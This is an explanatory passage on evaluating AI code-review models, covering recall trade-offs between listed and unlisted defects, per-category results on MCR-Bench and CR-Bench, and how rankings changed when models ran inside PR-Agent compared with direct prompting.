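The first reviewer's 10-point lead on the listed defects adds 4 points to its total recall. The second reviewer can cancel this with a lead of about 6.7 points on the unlisted defects. The second reviewer needs a smaller lead if the key lists a smaller share of the defects.

A ranking is more trustworthy when one reviewer leads on every type of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the largest share of known defects in each of MCR-Bench's 13 categories, so it would have had the highest recall with any mix of them. Large differences in ability also tend to persist when conditions change. In CR-Bench, both GPT-5 models found more known defects than both smaller open-weight models, whether or not the models could revise their reviews.

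A ranking of models may not apply to products that use them. Zheng and colleagues prompted models directly, then also ran six of them through PR-Agent, a program that manages the review and chooses what the model reads. Both comparisons used the same pull requests and answer key. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 with direct prompting but came fifth of six in PR-Agent, where DeepSeek V3.2 came first and Qwen3 Max rose from last place to second. PR-Agent was not designed for reviews with several rounds, so it may do better in ordinary use.

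A team should therefore test the complete product, with the files, documentation and instructions it will have in practice. If the team is mainly worried about misread requests, it could collect past changes in which an agent misunderstood the task, and give each candidate reviewer the original request along with the patch. A few dozen cases could show that a reviewer with a high benchmark score rarely finds this kind of error, though they would be too few to tell two similar reviewers apart.
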